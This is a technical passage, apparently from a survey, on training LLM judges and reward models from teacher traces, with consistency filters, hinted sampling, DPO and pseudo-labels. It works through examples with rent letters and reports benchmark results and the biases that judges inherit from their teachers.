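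The teacher judged every pair twice, with the stories in opposite order. Li and colleagues kept a pair for SFT only if both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice, which left about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third. On a separate test, Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with screenwriters 60.0% of the time. If it had done about as well on these pairs and given the same verdict in both orders, around 60% of them should have been kept. The much lower figure suggests that many verdicts depended on story order or chance. Random verdicts would still have let 25% of the pairs through, so some of the remaining traces may contain poor reasoning.

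The team also used several teachers, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to label additional pairs that no person had labelled. The teachers again judged each pair in both orders, and the team kept a pair only if all the verdicts agreed. The team used these pairs in a later round of GRPO, along with the human-labelled pairs that had failed the first filter. GRPO could use those failed pairs despite their unusable traces because it needs only a label to compute the reward.

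Agreement among several teachers removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but it favours obvious cases and leaves any bias they share.

The final 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, more than its teacher did. SFT alone brought it to 63.1%, a three-point lead over the teacher that could easily be chance with 500 pairs. Most of the improvement came from GRPO, where the judge learned from the screenwriters' choices on pairs that Gemini had judged wrongly or inconsistently, and from the labels the models agreed on. A judge can apparently outperform its teacher, but only with information from another source.

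### Taking more than a preference

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou and colleagues observe that developers often use a teacher only to pick the better of two answers. Their method also uses the teacher's corrections, its scores and the answers it generates. The student is a scalar model with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers are GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B.

To correct a rejected answer, the teacher compares it with its own answer, explains what is wrong and changes as little as possible. In one example, a user wants the last element of a Python list, and the rejected answer recommends `L[0]`, which returns the first. The correction changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. For the rent letters, the teacher would add the starting date to letter C and keep the warm wording. A student trained on both versions has to use the date to tell them apart, because their tone and layout are the same.

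The teacher's scores tell the student how much better one answer is. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the teacher's scores and $R$ for the student's number, training minimises

$$\Big(\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big)-\big(s^+-s^-\big)\Big)^2.$$

If the teacher gives letter C a 5 and its corrected version an 8, the student's scores for the two should also differ by 3. The usual pairwise loss rewards any increase in the gap, so it treats a missing date the same as a threat of eviction.

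Finally, the student keeps its ability to generate text and is trained to predict the teacher's answers. If the teacher is an open model with the same vocabulary, the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Zhou and colleagues expect this to preserve the student's general language ability while it learns to score.

They added the three parts one at a time. With GPT-4o as the teacher, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 70.3% to 72.7% with the score gaps, then to 76.8% with the corrections and 79.5% with the text prediction. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 75.7%, 78.7% and 80.2%. Each part was tested only on top of the earlier ones, so these results do not show what each would contribute alone.

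The corrections look like the most useful part for a generative judge, because a developer could add them directly to candidate lists. A generative judge already learns from the teacher's scores and writing when it trains on complete traces. The scoring prompts in *RM-Distiller* forbid any explanation, which keeps the output short when the student needs only numbers, but someone training a generative judge would have to collect the reasoning separately.

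### What the judge inherits

During SFT, a judge learns its teacher's habits along with its standards. If a teacher gives most good answers an 8, the judge is likely to do the same. It can also learn to be verbose. After SFT, the story judges wrote more than 3,000 tokens per comparison, a habit they probably learned from Gemini's traces. GRPO cut this to between 1,500 and 2,500 while accuracy rose, so much of the text was apparently unnecessary.

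A preference for long answers is more harmful, because it changes the scores. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on EvalBiasBench, which contains pairs of answers designed to mislead biased judges. Both teachers scored below chance on the pairs that test for length bias.

| Model | Accuracy on length pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (teacher) | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (teacher) | 47.1 |
| Student before training | 20.6 |
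| Student with GPT-4o's preferences only | 5.9 |
| Student with Qwen3-14B's preferences only | 11.8 |
| Student with the full method, GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Student with the full method, Qwen3-14B | 29.4 |

Training on preferences alone made the student more biased than it had been before, and more biased than either teacher. Independently sampled answers often differ in length as well as quality, so a small model can easily learn to judge by length. The full method did better, probably because a corrected answer is close in length to the original. However, the percentages all fit a set of only 34 pairs, in which case the difference between 5.9% and 17.7% would be four answers.

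The choice of teacher can affect which biases the judge inherits. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models used as judges and found a length bias in three, but not in Skywork, a dedicated reward model. It warns that a single accuracy figure against human preferences can hide such differences. Two teachers with the same accuracy could make different mistakes and pass them on to their students.

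A student can pick up its teacher's opinions even when the training data is about something else. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) fine-tuned students on ordinary tasks labelled by teachers whose values leaned towards different demographic groups. The students shifted towards their own teacher's values for every dataset, demographic attribute and student model tested. The effect was weakest in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the smallest model named. A judge of advice or political writing could therefore acquire its teacher's opinions from traces that never state them.

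A student model does not always inherit all of its teacher's quirks. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trained a ranking model on one language model's labels, trained a simpler student on that ranking model, and had a different language model evaluate both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the student scored 0.771 and its teacher 0.577. The paper attributes this gap to the student being too simple to learn the quirks its teacher had picked up from the labels. This is a plausible hypothesis about ranking, but it may not apply to a large generative judge, which has plenty of capacity to learn quirks.

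### Favour towards related models

A model used as a judge may also favour answers from models that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of each of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training to avoid earlier influence from other models. The three large models then compared the students' answers on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

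Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of model $i$'s student when model $j$ is the judge, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score for the two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. Having both teachers judge the same answers separates favouritism from quality, because a better student should win more often under both.

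The average score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%, and for the GPT-4o and Llama pair they were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). All the large scores involve Gemini, so the results don't show that every model favours its own students. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar answers, in which case neither would favour its own student much over the other's.

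The team then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relationship | Average leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Answers written by a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Answers written by a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
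| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

The judge's favour barely shrank after an extra generation of training. It fell to 5.2% when the students learned only from the large models' preferences between other models' answers. Training on a model's text seems to pass on much more of whatever the judge favours than training on its preferences does.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance or worse. The answers were distinguishable, though, since a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Another model did the rewriting, which may have made all the answers more alike in other ways.

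These experiments used the large models themselves as judges. A judge trained on GPT-4o's traces might also favour answers from a policy that had learned from GPT-4o, though Li and colleagues did not test this case. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which would cancel a bias that favoured every answer in a group equally, but a bias towards a style that some answers have more of would remain and push the policy further towards that style. A teacher unrelated to the policy is therefore the safer choice.

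Changing a judge's instructions does little to reduce its bias toward related models. On comparisons that people had judged, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related model's answer than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a modified prompt and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before giving its verdict. Measuring the bias on a separate set of examples and correcting the scores for it reduced the difference to 7.3. Both this correction and identifying which of a teacher's traces are wrong require labels from people.

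## Checking the teacher's scores against ground truth

If a teacher judges the rent letters eight times, some of the eight traces will probably contradict the human ratings. With a loose consistency filter, the judge trains on some of these traces and learns their mistakes, but a strict filter may leave too few traces to train on.

### Four acceptance rules

In the formulas below, $r_i$ is the label of answer $i$, $S_i$ is its score in the trace, and $n$ is the number of answers.

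Liu and colleagues accept a trace if the answer with the best label gets the highest score, with no tie. This is the top rule:

$$S_j > S_i \ \text{ for every } i \neq j, \qquad \text{where } j = \arg\max_l r_l.$$

When the teacher scores a single answer, there is no other answer to compare it with, so the score must equal the label exactly. The team uses single answers only for questions with verifiable solutions, where the label is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

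A tolerance rule requires each score to be close to its label:

$$|S_i - r_i| < \tau \ \text{ for every } i.$$

In *EQA-RM*, Chen, Tan and Chen (2025) used this rule to train a judge for agents that look through a video of a room and answer questions about it, such as where the black backpack is. Their judge scores one answer at a time, so applying the rule to every answer in a list extends their method.

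A developer who has a rating for every answer could also require the full order to match:

$$(S_i - S_j)(r_i - r_j) > 0 \ \text{ for every pair } i<j.$$

A more lenient version requires only a set share $q$ of the pairs to be in the right order:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i - S_j)(r_i - r_j) > 0\big] \ge q,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Neither team uses the full-order rule or the pair rule, but both are natural options for lists like the rent letters.

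People rated letters A to D at 8, 6, 5 and 2. The table applies the four rules to four invented traces, with a tolerance of 1.5 and a required share of five out of six pairs.

| Trace | Scores for A, B, C, D | Top rule | Tolerance | Full order | Pair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 7, 5, 2 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | 9, 5, 7, 3 | keep | drop | drop | keep |
| 3 | 7, 7, 6, 1 | drop | keep | drop | keep |
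| 4 | 6, 8, 5, 2 | drop | drop | drop | keep |

The pair rule keeps trace 4 even though the trace ranks the wrong letter first, because A against B is only one of six pairs. The top rule checks only first place, so it would accept scores of 9, 1, 1 and 8, even though they put the letter that threatens eviction far above the curt one.

Scoring errors below first place matter if the judge later supplies rewards for GRPO, because GRPO uses every score in the group. With the scores in trace 2, letter C (warm, but without the starting date) gets an advantage of about +0.45 and letter B gets −0.45. With the human ratings, B gets about +0.35 and C gets −0.12. The top rule accepts trace 2, but a policy trained on its scores would learn to leave out the date.

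Trace 3 fails the top rule because A and B tie. Liu and colleagues are more lenient in their benchmark tests. They shuffle the answers and take the first one with the highest score, so the same tie would count as correct about half the time.

The tolerance rule only makes sense if the teacher and the people who rated the answers use the scale in the same way. A harsher teacher might score the letters 6, 4, 3 and 1, which is the right order, and still fail on three of them. The rule doesn't work with preference datasets, because they contain no ratings. With single answers, it can also reward a judge for staying near the middle of the scale. In their tests, Chen and colleagues count a score as accurate if it is within 2 points of the label, so a judge that always answered 5 would count as accurate whenever the label was between 3 and 7. A list with a wide range of quality makes this problem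 visible, because four 5s would miss both A and D by three points.

For rated lists, a reasonable compromise would be to check only pairs whose labels differ by at least two points. For the rent letters, that excludes the pair B and C, whose ratings are too close to trust. This check would keep traces 1 and 2 and drop the trace with scores of 9, 1, 1 and 8.

### How often a guess passes

A teacher can pass the filter without understanding the letters. Suppose it gives the four letters different scores at random. A quarter of such traces pass the top rule, but only 1 of the 24 possible orders passes the full-order rule. The pair rule accepts that order and the three others that swap two neighbours, so 4 in 24 pass. More attempts give luck more chances:

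| Rule | One random trace (%) | At least one of three (%) | At least one of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top rule | 25 | 58 | 90 |
| Five of six pairs | 17 | 42 | 77 |
| Full order | 4 | 12 | 29 |

The tolerance rule is harder to pass by luck. If each score is an independent random whole number from 1 to 10, three values lie within 1.5 of each label, so the chance that all four scores are close enough is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 6%.

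If the teacher sometimes guesses, some of its traces will be accepted by luck. Suppose it works out the right order in half of its attempts and guesses in the other half. Guesses would then make up 20% of the accepted traces under the top rule and 4% under the full-order rule. The reasoning in a lucky trace is unlikely to be worth copying, but none of these rules checks the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues limit this problem by using only three attempts, but random scoring would still get at least one trace through for 58% of four-answer lists and 88% of pairs. A developer who wants more attempts could require a minimum pass rate. If at least four of eight traces had to pass the top rule, random scoring would get a four-answer list accepted only 11% of the time, compared with 90% if one passing trace were enough.

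### When the label is wrong

These rules treat the label as correct, but people often give a different answer when asked again. Suppose the labels are wrong on 20% of pairs and the teacher is also wrong on 20%, independently of the labels. Both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones agree, so the filter accepts 68% of the traces, and the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong is

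$$\frac{0.04}{0.64+0.04} \approx 5.9\%.$$

The accepted verdicts are therefore much more reliable than the labels or the teacher's verdicts alone. However, half of the rejected traces had correct verdicts, because the label was wrong in half of the cases where the teacher disagreed with it.

This improvement depends on the errors being independent. If the label and the teacher are each still wrong on 20% of the pairs, and both are wrong on a share $b$, they agree on a share $0.6 + 2b$, and a share $b/(0.6+2b)$ of the accepted verdicts is wrong.

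| Pairs on which both are wrong (%) | Traces accepted (%) | Accepted verdicts that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 68 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 80 | 12.5 |
| 20 (identical errors) | 100 | 20 |

If the teacher and the ground-truth labels make identical errors, the filter removes nothing. As they share more errors, the filter becomes less useful and the pass rate rises, so a high pass rate could mean either that the teacher is good or that it shares the labels' mistakes.

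A preference for long answers could cause such shared errors. If annotators and the teacher both favour the longer of two letters, they will both choose the wrong one in many pairs where the shorter is better. To produce the labels in EQA-RM, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the correct answer and scored each response, and people then checked the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in Gemini could affect the labels and therefore the filter.

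In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers. To guard against length bias, they balanced the data so that the labelled winner was the longer answer half the time. A teacher that judged by length alone would then agree with only half of the labels. Balancing helps only with biases that a developer can name and measure. For other biases, a developer could have new annotators judge a sample of the accepted traces, ideally people with more time or expertise than the original labellers.

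### Lists that always pass or never pass

Liu and colleagues drop a list from the ordinary SFT traces if all three attempts pass, because they consider it too easy, and Chen and colleagues do the same with single answers. Yu and colleagues do nearly the opposite, keeping a judgment for SFT only if GPT-4o picked the labelled winner in both answer orders, which favours the clearest cases. This is partly because they use SFT to teach the form of a careful judgment and leave the hard pairs to a later stage.

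A list that is easy for the teacher may still be hard for the student. Liu and colleagues' teacher, DeepSeek-V2.5, has 236 billion parameters, while the main version of DeepSeek-GRM has 27 billion. Measuring difficulty with the model being trained would be more direct, but for the GRPO stage the team removed lists that a small chat model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, got right in all three attempts.

The number of attempts also affects which lists count as easy. If a teacher passes 90% of its attempts at a list, it has a 73% chance of passing three in a row but only a 43% chance of passing eight in a row.

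Dropping easy lists can also raise the share of wrong verdicts among the accepted traces when some labels are wrong. Suppose again that 20% of the labels on a set of pairs are wrong, and that each of the teacher's three attempts is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three attempts agree with the label on 41% of the pairs, and 99.6% of those labels are right. Dropping these easy pairs removes the most reliable labels, so the share of wrong verdicts among the accepted traces rises from 5.9% to 14.3%. If one trace from each easy pair were kept, the share would be 9.6%.

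Most of the wrong labels should be in lists on which no trace passes. In the same example, all three attempts contradict the label on 11% of the pairs, and 94% of those labels are wrong. Real attempts are not independent, since a teacher that misreads a pair once will probably misread it again. If it made the same mistake every time, only half of the labels on such pairs would be wrong. Even so, a developer who can pay for more annotation could sensibly start with these lists.

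### Showing the teacher the answer

Pretrained models struggled to judge some lists correctly in a few attempts, so Liu and colleagues added one trace per list that was generated with a hint giving the best answer. They call this hinted sampling. For lists from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the hint also included how strongly people had preferred that answer. The team dropped a hinted trace only if its scores still contradicted the label.

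In the rent-letter example, a hint allows the shortcuts mentioned earlier. Without one, a teacher has to detect that letter C leaves out the starting date before it can explain why C is worse than A. If the prompt names A as the best letter, the teacher can write that A is "the most complete and considerate", give it a 9 and pass the check. The problem is worse in mathematics, where a useful judgment has to find the step that went wrong. A teacher told that the second solution is correct can just write that it "reaches the right result". Removing the hinted traces hurt Liu and colleagues' judge less than removing the ordinary ones, and they suspect that shortcuts are the reason.

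A hint also weakens the filter, because the teacher has already seen the label its scores are checked against. A teacher that always follows the hint repeats every wrong label and writes an argument for it. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the hinted verdicts would be wrong, compared with 5.9% of the unhinted verdicts that pass the filter in the example with independent errors. In that example, half of the labels on pairs the teacher failed are wrong, so if hints were used only on those pairs, half of the hinted traces would argue for the worse answer.

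Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the labels and the training traces from different models. Gemini wrote a critique along with each score, but they did not train the judge on those critiques, because Gemini had seen the correct answer and the judge would have to work without it. The traces that went through the filter came from a model that had not seen the answer.

A reference solution would be a less revealing hint than naming the winner, because the teacher would still have to compare each answer with it. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM reference solutions on PPE Correctness, its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. However, the teacher's traces might then refer to a solution that the judge won't have, and open-ended tasks rarely have a reference solution.

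### Learning from failed judgments

Training on filtered traces does not always make the judge more accurate. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, on filtered traces from a pool of 697 examples. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 33.1% to 31.7%. They suggest that SFT on so few examples mainly taught it the output format. A further round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 42.5%. The reward was for accurate scores, plus a bonus when the judge did at least about as well on the original material as on versions with shuffled frames, masked images or altered reasoning. The same reinforcement learning without SFT reached only 32.1%, so the filtered traces helped as a starting point.

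SFT cannot use the traces that fail the filter, but Yu and colleagues used the pairs behind them for a different kind of training. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the accepted judgments. They then had this model write six judgments for each of a set of pairs, mostly ones that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently. They compared the verdicts with each pair's label to get correct and incorrect judgments of the same pair.

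They trained on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one text over another. With $c^+$ for a correct judgment, $c^-$ for an incorrect one and $x$ for the judging prompt, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(c^+\mid x)}{P_0(c^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(c^-\mid x)}{P_0(c^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $P_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts (0.1 here). Only the difference between the two terms matters, so the loss could fall even while the correct judgment became less likely. Yu and colleagues added a small SFT term on $c^+$, which works against this.

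For the rent letters, the judge might prefer C to A for its warmth in one attempt, and prefer A in another because C leaves out the date. DPO would train the judge towards the second judgment and away from the first. The method needs at least one correct and one incorrect judgment for each pair, so it can't use some very hard pairs. If the judge is right 30% of the time, six attempts include both kinds with probability 88%. If it is right 10% of the time, the probability falls to 47%.

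On RewardBench, the judge scored 87.7% after SFT and 92.7% after DPO. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 87.0% with no judge training and 91.8% with DPO alone, so most of the improvement came from the DPO stage, which was built on failed cases. Compared with the instruction-tuned model, the final judge improved most on reasoning, from 87.5% to 98.8%, and rose from 76.1% to 83.3% on difficult chat comparisons. The reasoning score may be inflated, because that part of RewardBench consists mainly of step-by-step maths data from the same research project as some of the training pairs. Yu and colleagues did check that no test items were in the training data.

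Labels on maths problems are rarely wrong. On open-ended pairs, many of the judge's apparent failures may come from bad labels, and DPO would then train the judge away from the better verdict. A developer should probably relabel those pairs before using them for DPO.

Failed traces can also train a separate filter for use after training, when there are no labels. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model, the meta RM, to predict whether a trace would pass the top rule. They then sampled 32 judgments from DeepSeek-GRM for each test item and pooled only the half that the meta RM rated highest. This raised the average score from 71.0 to 72.8.

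### Training without labels

When there are no human labels, a model's own repeated verdicts can take their place. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, a method from the Chinese company Baidu, build a substitute label (a pseudo-label) for each pair of answers. The model judges the pair eight times, and each verdict $y_k$ is −1 if it prefers the first answer and +1 if it prefers the second. The pseudo-label combines the average of these verdicts with the average of the $m$ pseudo-labels the pair has received so far:

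$$\hat y = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} y_k + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\hat y_t\right).$$

Suppose five of the eight verdicts are for the first answer, which gives an average of −0.25, and three of the pair's four earlier pseudo-labels were for the second, which gives an average of +0.5. The sum is positive, so the new pseudo-label is for the second answer. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no reward.

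In GRPO, each judgment then gets a reward of +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it contradicts it. A matching judgment gets another 0.1 if its critique is among the most similar in meaning to the others in the group.

Liang and colleagues report an average gain of 1.5% over GRPO with human labels. Their results for four models show gains of 1.2, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 points, which average about 1.3. A comparison without the critique bonus suggests that a model's own votes were about as good as human labels. With these pseudo-labels alone, Qwen3-4B averaged 70.3 and Qwen3-8B averaged 72.2, compared with 69.8 and 72.5 with human labels. Adding the bonus raised the averages to 71.0 and 73.5. Liang and colleagues don't report results for human labels with the same bonus.

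The training also used some human labels. The prompts came from the HelpSteer3 preference data, and the team used its labels to remove every pair that the model judged correctly eight times out of eight, which a developer without labels could not do. This left 13,236 pairs for Qwen3-4B and 10,340 for the stronger Qwen3-14B.

The main risk is that most of the model's votes share the same error. If the model is right about a pair only 40% of the time, a majority vote of eight is right 17% of the time, tied 23% and wrong 59%. Among votes that aren't tied, the model's usual mistake therefore becomes more common. The earlier pseudo-labels can preserve that mistake, and GRPO rewards the model for repeating it. If a model always prefers the longer letter, its votes will be unanimous, and nothing in the method will reveal the bias.

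This risk seems to have done little damage in Liang and colleagues' experiments. The pseudo-labels matched the human labels 80.3% of the time at the start and 91.5% after 320 training steps, and removing the mismatched ones changed Qwen3-8B's average only from 73.5 to 73.3. The earlier pseudo-labels probably helped, because leaving them out lowered the average to 70.4. But the model was already right on most pairs when training began. The same procedure could make a model worse on a kind of writing where it was usually wrong, and a developer would need at least a small set of human labels to find out.

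## Fine-tuning the judge on accepted traces

Each trace that passes the consistency filter becomes an SFT example. The input is the judging prompt, which contains the instructions, the user's request and the candidate answers. The target is the full trace, from the first criterion to the last score.

### What the loss teaches

With $x$ for the judging prompt and $c_1,\dots,c_T$ for the tokens of an accepted trace, SFT minimises

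$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each token, given everything before it. The sum covers the trace and leaves out the prompt, as it does in the training described by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. If it included the prompt, the judge would also practise writing the candidate answers, including the letter that threatens eviction.

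Suppose a trace gives letter B a 7, and the judge currently assigns that token a probability of 0.2. The token then adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds 0.51. The loss doesn't depend on where the remaining 0.4 goes, so it is the same whether the judge puts that probability on 6 or on 1.

Scores are also a very small part of what the judge learns to reproduce, making up only four of the roughly 300 tokens in the rent-letter trace shown earlier. The judge learns the tags most easily because they appear in the same places in every trace, and it takes longer to learn the criteria. If accepted traces about practical letters usually put missing facts ahead of tone, the judge becomes more likely to do the same for a letter it has not seen.

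The judge learns how to use the scale from how often each score appears in the accepted traces. If half of them give answer B a 6 and half give it a 7, the loss is lowest when the judge assigns each score a probability of one half. The filter also affects these frequencies. The top rule rejects every trace with a tie for first place, so a judge trained on the accepted ones will probably name a single winner even when two answers are equally good.

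*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes the reasoning from a fixed share of the accepted traces and changes the prompt in those examples to ask only for a verdict. Nearly all of the loss on these examples falls on the verdict, which gives it more weight in training. The judge can also give verdicts without writing out its reasoning, which saves time when there are many answers to compare.

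Leaving the end-of-text token out of the fine-tuning loss can keep a model from learning when to stop. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, at first omitted the token when fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions to counting problems, and 36% of the model's solutions to the validation problems reached the length limit. Chaudhry restarted the runs with the token included. With the same mistake, a judge that is meant to end with its scores might write them readably but then add pages of unwanted text, and a program that takes the last number would read the wrong one.

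### Sampling from the judge itself

A judge trained on a teacher's traces practises in conditions that differ from its later work. During SFT it predicts each token after text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it begins an assessment in a way that the teacher never would, it has had no practice at going on from there. Xu and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to let the judge write its own training traces. One round of their loop has four steps:

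1. The judge writes $K$ traces for each labelled list.
2. The consistency filter removes the traces that contradict the label.
3. SFT trains the judge on one or more of the remaining traces per list.
4. The updated judge writes the traces for the next round.

The judge could already write every trace in this loop, so only the labels add new information. If the judge puts letter A first in five of eight attempts and letter C first in the other three, SFT on the five accepted traces makes it more likely to put A first. It may also learn whatever distinguishes those five, such as checking for a starting date. But if none of the eight attempts puts A first, the list contributes no training traces, whereas a stronger teacher might have supplied a usable one.

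### The link to reinforcement learning

Let $A(c)$ be 1 if the filter accepts trace $c$ and 0 if it rejects it. The judge's pass rate on a list is then

$$p(\theta) = \sum_c P_\theta(c\mid x)\,A(c).$$

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an accepted trace and 0 for a rejected one tries to raise this number. Because $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, the direction in which $p$ rises fastest is

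$$\nabla p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_\theta}\big[A(c)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(c\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the judge samples $K$ traces and SFT trains on every accepted one. Each accepted trace contributes $\nabla\log P_\theta(c\mid x)$ and rejected traces contribute nothing, so the expected update is $K$ times the same expression. The first SFT step on a judge's own accepted traces is therefore, on average, a reinforcement learning step. After that the methods differ because reinforcement learning samples new traces from the updated judge, while SFT keeps training on the old ones, often for several passes.

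The expectation can be split into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(c)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(c\mid x)\big] = p\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log P_\theta(c\mid x)\,\big|\,A(c)=1\big].$$

The first factor weights each list in proportion to its pass rate, and the second is the average update from one accepted trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive this pass-rate weight both for SFT on accepted samples and for reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward, and conclude that both favour easy questions. They also show that GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, changes the weight to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A list with a pass rate of 90% then has a weight of 3 and one with a pass rate of 10% has a weight of 1/3, which is the same nine-to-one ratio as when the weight is proportional to the pass rate.

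Keeping a single accepted trace per list changes the balance. If the developer picks it at random from the accepted ones, the average update per trace stays the same, but the list now counts whenever at least one attempt passes. Its weight is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

The table shows the expected number of traces per list for eight attempts. The last column drops any list on which every attempt passes, as Liu and colleagues did with three attempts.

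| Pass rate of the list (%) | Keep all accepted | Keep one | Keep all, but drop the list if all eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7.2 | 1.00 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

These counts overstate how strongly easy lists affect the judge's verdicts at the start. The accepted traces for an easy list are mostly what the judge would have written anyway, so copying them changes little. Writing $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds of passing gives

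$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla \ell.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 at a pass rate of 10% or 90% and peaks at 0.25 at 50%. If the log-odds are about equally hard to shift on every list, the first update raises the pass rate most on lists that the judge gets right about half the time. The counts matter more as SFT goes on, because the judge makes repeated passes over a fixed set of traces that come mostly from easy lists. They also matter when a teacher wrote the traces, since even the traces for an easy list may contain wording that is new to the judge.

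Keeping one trace per list can give hard lists more weight, but it also lets in more wrong labels. In the earlier example, the labels and the verdicts were each wrong 20% of the time, independently, and 5.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. With eight attempts, keeping one trace per pair raises this to 17%, because a pair with a wrong label usually yields at least one accepted trace. Requiring at least four of the eight attempts to pass before keeping one lowers the error rate to 1.4%.

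That minimum would also remove correctly labelled pairs that are hard for the judge. This loss would not be worthwhile for maths problems with known answers, but it probably is for letters and stories, where people often contradict their own earlier choices. A pass rate of 10% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge's disagreement with the label is systematic and may be correct.

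### What each part added to DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues measured how much worse their judge performed when they left out parts of its training. The table shows each version's overall score across several reward-model benchmarks at temperature 0.

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SFT on all accepted traces and general instruction data | 68.8 |
| The same, without hinted traces | 68.0 |
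| The same, without unhinted traces | 67.4 |
| The same, without either kind of trace | 66.1 |
| SFT without general instruction data | 63.3 |
| SFT on everything, then GRPO | 69.9 |
| SFT without accepted traces, then GRPO | 68.7 |

Removing the hinted traces lowered the score by 0.8 points, and removing the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4. Removing both lowered it by 2.7, somewhat more than the sum of the two separate drops, so each kind seems to partly compensate when the other is missing.

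Leaving out the general instruction data, which contains no judgments, caused the biggest drop in performance. A judge trained only on judgments may become worse at following instructions or understanding the answers it assesses. Liu and colleagues call this data essential but do not test how much of it is needed.

From a baseline of 66.1, fine-tuning on the accepted traces alone added 2.7 points, GRPO alone added 2.6, and both together added 3.8. The gains from the two stages therefore overlap considerably, and a developer who could run only one would have done about equally well with either. The derivation above makes this overlap less surprising, since both stages make judgments that agree with the labels more likely.

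Liu and colleagues used the SFT stage to teach the judge to write criteria and assessments in the right format for any number of answers. In GRPO, the judge then received a reward of 1 if its scores satisfied the top rule and −1 if they did not, with no separate reward for correct format. To protect the format, the team used a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty would also tend to preserve any faults the judge had after SFT, so the starting model matters.

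The extra 1.1 points from GRPO came mostly from RMB and RewardBench, where the judge gained 2.0 and 1.5 points. It gained only 0.6 on PPE Preference and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. GRPO helped more when the judge pooled several runs. With one run at temperature 0.5, the judge scored 67.8 before GRPO and 67.9 after, but with eight runs it scored 69.3 before and 70.6 after.

Liu and colleagues trained a conventional language-model judge from the same base model on all the compatible data, and it scored 67.8. The SFT version of DeepSeek-GRM scored only one point higher. Its ability to score one answer or a long list in the same format may be more useful than the extra point.

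### Rounds without human labels

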